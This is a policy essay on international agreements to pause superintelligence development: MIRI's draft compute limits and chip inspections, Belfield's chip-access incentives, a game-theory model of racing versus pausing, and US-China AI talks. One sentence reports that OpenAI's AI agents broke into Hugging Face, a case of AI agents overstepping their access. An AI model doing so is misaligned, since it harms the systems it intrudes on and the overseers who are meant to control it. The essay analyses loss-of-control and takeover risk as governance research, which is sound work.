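Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply this design to AI in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want governments to prevent its creation until somebody knows how to make it safe, which might take decades. Even readers who find this fear exaggerated can learn from the draft what two mutually distrustful governments would have to show each other.

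An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could later admit other states that are powerful or have particular leverage over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join the agreement but only a few to sit on the council, because the limits may need to change quickly and each additional state with a veto makes that harder. They want to avoid the situation of the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it.

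The draft limits how many computing operations anyone may use to train a model. Training runs below $10^{22}$ operations need no approval, runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are forbidden. These limits are very low. California's law on frontier models covers those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a hundred times the draft's maximum. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models from 2025, took about four and five times the maximum, respectively. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they would rather set the limits too low than too high.

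The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take about two years to reach $10^{24}$ operations but a week to reach $10^{22}$. A small hidden cluster could therefore train a model that should have had approval, but it could hardly train a forbidden one unless its owner linked it to many others.

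Verification starts with finding the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to locate those already in use. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would then check whether the chips at each monitored site were running a finished model or training a new one. At first they would need continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might later replace some visits.

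Neither government would have to rely solely on the technical body, because the draft protects the efforts of the United States and China to gather their own information about each other and everyone else. That makes it more realistic than a plan that requires the United States to trust an international body. But it would send American inspectors to check chips in Inner Mongolia and Chinese inspectors to check chips in Texas. Allowing the Chinese inspections would require an act of Congress and an exemption from export controls.

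Checking research would be harder than checking chips. Better algorithms could make a model more capable without more compute, so the draft restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. A data centre needs megawatts of power, but researchers may need very little equipment, so a government that wanted to cheat could probably hide a few dozen mathematicians. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would also face a serious First Amendment challenge.

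Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and cost the industry and its investors money. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist. They insist on including both countries because, if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both paused with no enforcement elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They expect most other countries to join for security and access to AI infrastructure, and would impose sanctions on some of those that didn't.

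### Chips as a reward for joining

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an approach that starts with the United States and its allies, later adds other countries and relies more on rewards. Each state would first regulate its own developers, requiring them to notify the government before a frontier training run, assess its risks, protect the model from theft, report the use of large data centres and submit the model to independent tests.

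An International AI Agency would then check that each state's regulation was good enough. It could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests and agreed safeguards and trying data centre inspections last. The agency would also promote research and share AI's benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

A Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to accept the agency's checks, because only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. To enforce this, members would give every such chip an identity number, record who owned it and audit a random sample. Belfield takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology.

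The agency would own no chips, so it could only ask the countries that sell them to refuse uncertified buyers. For now, a refusal would hurt those buyers, because American companies design most AI chips and companies in allied countries control essential steps in making them. Belfield points out that many of these steps depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. But if the United States stayed out, its companies could sell to uncertified countries, and the agency couldn't credibly threaten to cut the United States off from American chips. Access to chips can therefore draw in Brazil or India once the United States has joined for some other reason.

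China is an intermediate case, since it wants better chips but is learning to do without them. Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence, though he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he's right, access to the best American chips would still be valuable to Chinese developers, but their government may value independence more.

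On 16 November the United States also tightened its rules on smuggled chips and renting compute abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggling. Closing these routes makes legal chip imports more valuable as a reward, if Washington is willing to offer them.

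It is doubtful that Belfield's plan would suit both the United States and China. Certification is a condition for buying chips but doesn't entitle anyone to them. If the United States still refused to sell its best chips to China after certification, China would get nothing for accepting the inspections. If the United States sold them freely, it would give up the advantage its export controls are meant to protect. An agreement would have to specify how many chips a certified China could buy, and that would be harder to negotiate than safety.

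Suppliers can also give the reward to states that haven't earned it. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2008 the United States persuaded the nuclear suppliers to exempt India from their rule against selling reactors and fuel to countries that don't accept full inspections. Washington wanted a closer partnership with India, and it would presumably seek a similar exemption for a useful ally with poor AI regulation.

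### When would a pause be in a state's interest?

Both plans assume that the United States and China could each decide they were better off inside an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to find out when that would be true. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

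The players are two states, and each either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Racing makes a state more likely to get there first. But if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built, which is a disaster for both. A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, and losing control costs each state $C$. In a winner-takes-all contest, where $W=1$, a state's expected payoff is

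$$p\,[s-(1-s)C]-(1-p)(1-s')C.$$

Here $p$ is the state's chance of winning, $s$ is the chance that its own victory would be safe, and $s'$ is the chance that its rival's would be. The chance of a safe victory is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

For example, two equally capable states might think losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good, so $C=3$. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If one races and the other pauses, the paper's formula gives the racer an 82% chance of winning when uncertainty about the technology is low. The racer's payoff is then $0.82\times(0.85-0.15\times3)$, or about 0.33. The table gives one state's payoff in each case.

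| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Race** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by copying the other. If its rival pauses, it gets 0.50 by pausing and only 0.33 by racing. If its rival races, it loses less by racing than by pausing. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so two states could remain stuck in a race that neither wants. This differs from the earlier example of two developers, which was a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone would not help.

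The result depends mainly on $C$. For these two states, racing is always better if $C$ is below about 1.6, and pausing is always better if it is above about 8.9. In between, a pause requires them to trust each other. Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, because the state that comes second has less to fear.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, that it would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, also makes the race dangerous. A state about to lose would have every reason to stop its rival before it finished, by sabotage or even war. Racing also leaves less time for safety, so the winner may lose control of the system, and whoever does control it would have enough power to threaten democracy at home.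 Katzke and Futerman therefore also see the race as a problem of trust, and think cooperation is in America's interest.

The argument is strongest against people who believe both that superintelligence would decide the contest with China and that the United States can safely win it. It is weaker against people who expect AI to bring gradual economic and military gains. On that view, neither side would start a war to stop the other from getting a slightly better model, but neither has much reason to accept foreign inspectors.

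A state that doubts verification has a better reason to refuse. In the example above, pausing is the better choice only if the state thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to actually pause. If $C$ is 2 instead of 3, the threshold rises to 79%. A government that is less afraid of losing control therefore needs better inspections before it will join, but it is also less likely to let inspectors in.

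A state that expects to win may also refuse, if it expects a pause to end its lead. Suppose the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both states behave alike. In the model, a leader that would keep its lead after a mutual pause should agree to one once $C$ exceeds about 0.4, while its rival should wait until $C$ exceeds 2.8, because the leader has less to gain by hurrying. If the leader expected to be level with its rival afterwards, it would need a $C$ of about 2.1, roughly five times as high, before it agreed. Scher and colleagues say openly that their agreement would give up America's lead.

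Trump thinks the United States is well ahead of China, and at the Asia-Pacific summit in November he called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that believes both has a low $C$ and a lead to protect, so under the model it has little reason to pause.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the creation of the safety institutes. The order is already out of date as evidence, since Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The polls matter more. In one, about 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In practice, however, a state's $C$ is its leaders' own estimate of it.

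### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump rejects global regulation of AI but is willing to discuss AI's risks with Chinese President Xi Jinping. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

On 25 September, after Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's text came out the next day and is nearly identical, but it says "AI" and schedules the next exchange for November rather than by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said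 the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but China continued to use "AI".

Neither text defines an incident or specifies who would answer the call. The channel could still help if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would need technical staff to judge what had happened.

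Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to go beyond a hotline and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither country would have to show the other a model to do this. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought anything like an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

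Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so it depends on Bessent's account of the conversation. Nobody has explained how either country would check compliance.

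It is less clear whether the dialogue itself met again. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next round for 27 November. By early December neither government was known to have published an outcome, but the first round also took place quietly, and Beijing confirmed it only afterwards.

Chip policy could easily disrupt these talks, because the same officials handle AI safety and trade. China's commerce ministry said the American restrictions of 16 November violated understandings between the two presidents, and it warned of countermeasures. But a week later it extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

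The dialogue falls far short of the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues imagine, but it shows one advantage of starting with two states. On a two-member council, the United States would have a veto, so no rule could apply to American companies without its consent. It would still be very hard to persuade the United States to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

### Rules that other states didn't write

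A council of the United States and China would decide how much compute a French or South Korean company could use. France could refuse to join, but Scher and colleagues propose pressuring states that refuse with sanctions, visa bans and export controls. They also propose disrupting attempts to build superintelligence "if needed". The Trump administration's accountability argument against global governance is stronger here, because French voters cannot remove the American president or the Chinese leadership.

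China might find this awkward too. In September, a spokesman for its foreign ministry was asked whether the dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI globally. He replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China would also have to explain to the other members of WAICO, most of them developing countries, why they had no seat on the council.

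Other states may still be able to change an agreement that the United States and China draft first. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a conference in Geneva. Over the following months, states without nuclear weapons obtained stronger promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. More than 180 of them eventually joined. They still complain, with reason, that the nuclear powers haven't kept the disarmament commitment, so states that join an AI agreement later should ask for benefits they would receive early, such as chips or money.

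The council could also admit states such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies supply the chip industry. This would make it more legitimate and help with enforcement, but each new member with a veto would make the limits harder to change. A compromise would be to let all members vote on how to share AI's benefits while leaving the training limits to the council. Most countries have no company that could train a model above the limits, so they would lose little by not voting on them.

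### After the next election

A president can withdraw the United States from most agreements alone, and each new president may want to. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats a state as a single player, while real politicians face elections every few years and may prefer a quick gain to a long-term interest. China knows this and would hesitate to let its developers fall behind in return for an American promise that might last only until January 2029.

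Some agreements have survived, however. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Five presidents after Richard Nixon kept it, including Ronald Reagan, who wanted to build the kind of defence it restricted. George W. Bush gave six months' notice and left in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. Each side had kept to the treaty partly because leaving would have freed the other, and the United States and China would have the same reason to keep to a limit on training.

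An AI agreement would be easier to leave than a treaty that had destroyed weapons. Under the 2025 draft, the chips would stay in monitored buildings, so a state that left could start a large training run almost at once. But it would first have to expel the inspectors, which would warn its rival. The two countries could reduce the temptation to leave by keeping some of each country's chips switched off, or by agreeing that some machines would run only with both governments' authorisation. A country that left would then need time to recover its full capacity, and the other could use that time to respond.

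### As more actors reach the frontier

An agreement between the United States and China may also stop being enough. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, warns that more actors may need to consent as AI capability spreads. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players to their game would make a pause rational in fewer situations, because each state would have more rivals to worry about.

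The limits would weaken over time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling about tenfold every two years, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take $10^{24}$ in four years and could then be legal under the draft. In eight years it will take $10^{22}$, which 16 of today's chips in a basement could perform in a week. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, and want a council small enough to lower the limits quickly.

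One argument for acting quickly is that only Washington and Beijing need to be persuaded for now. A pause by the two leading countries might also slow everyone else, because followers would have no better models to distil. But governments can also use urgency to excuse a bad agreement. If the two governments set limits before anyone could verify them, a state that complied could not know whether the other had, and it might leave at the first rumour of cheating. They could safely begin sooner with steps that are useful even if the other side cheats, such as reporting incidents and registering new chips.
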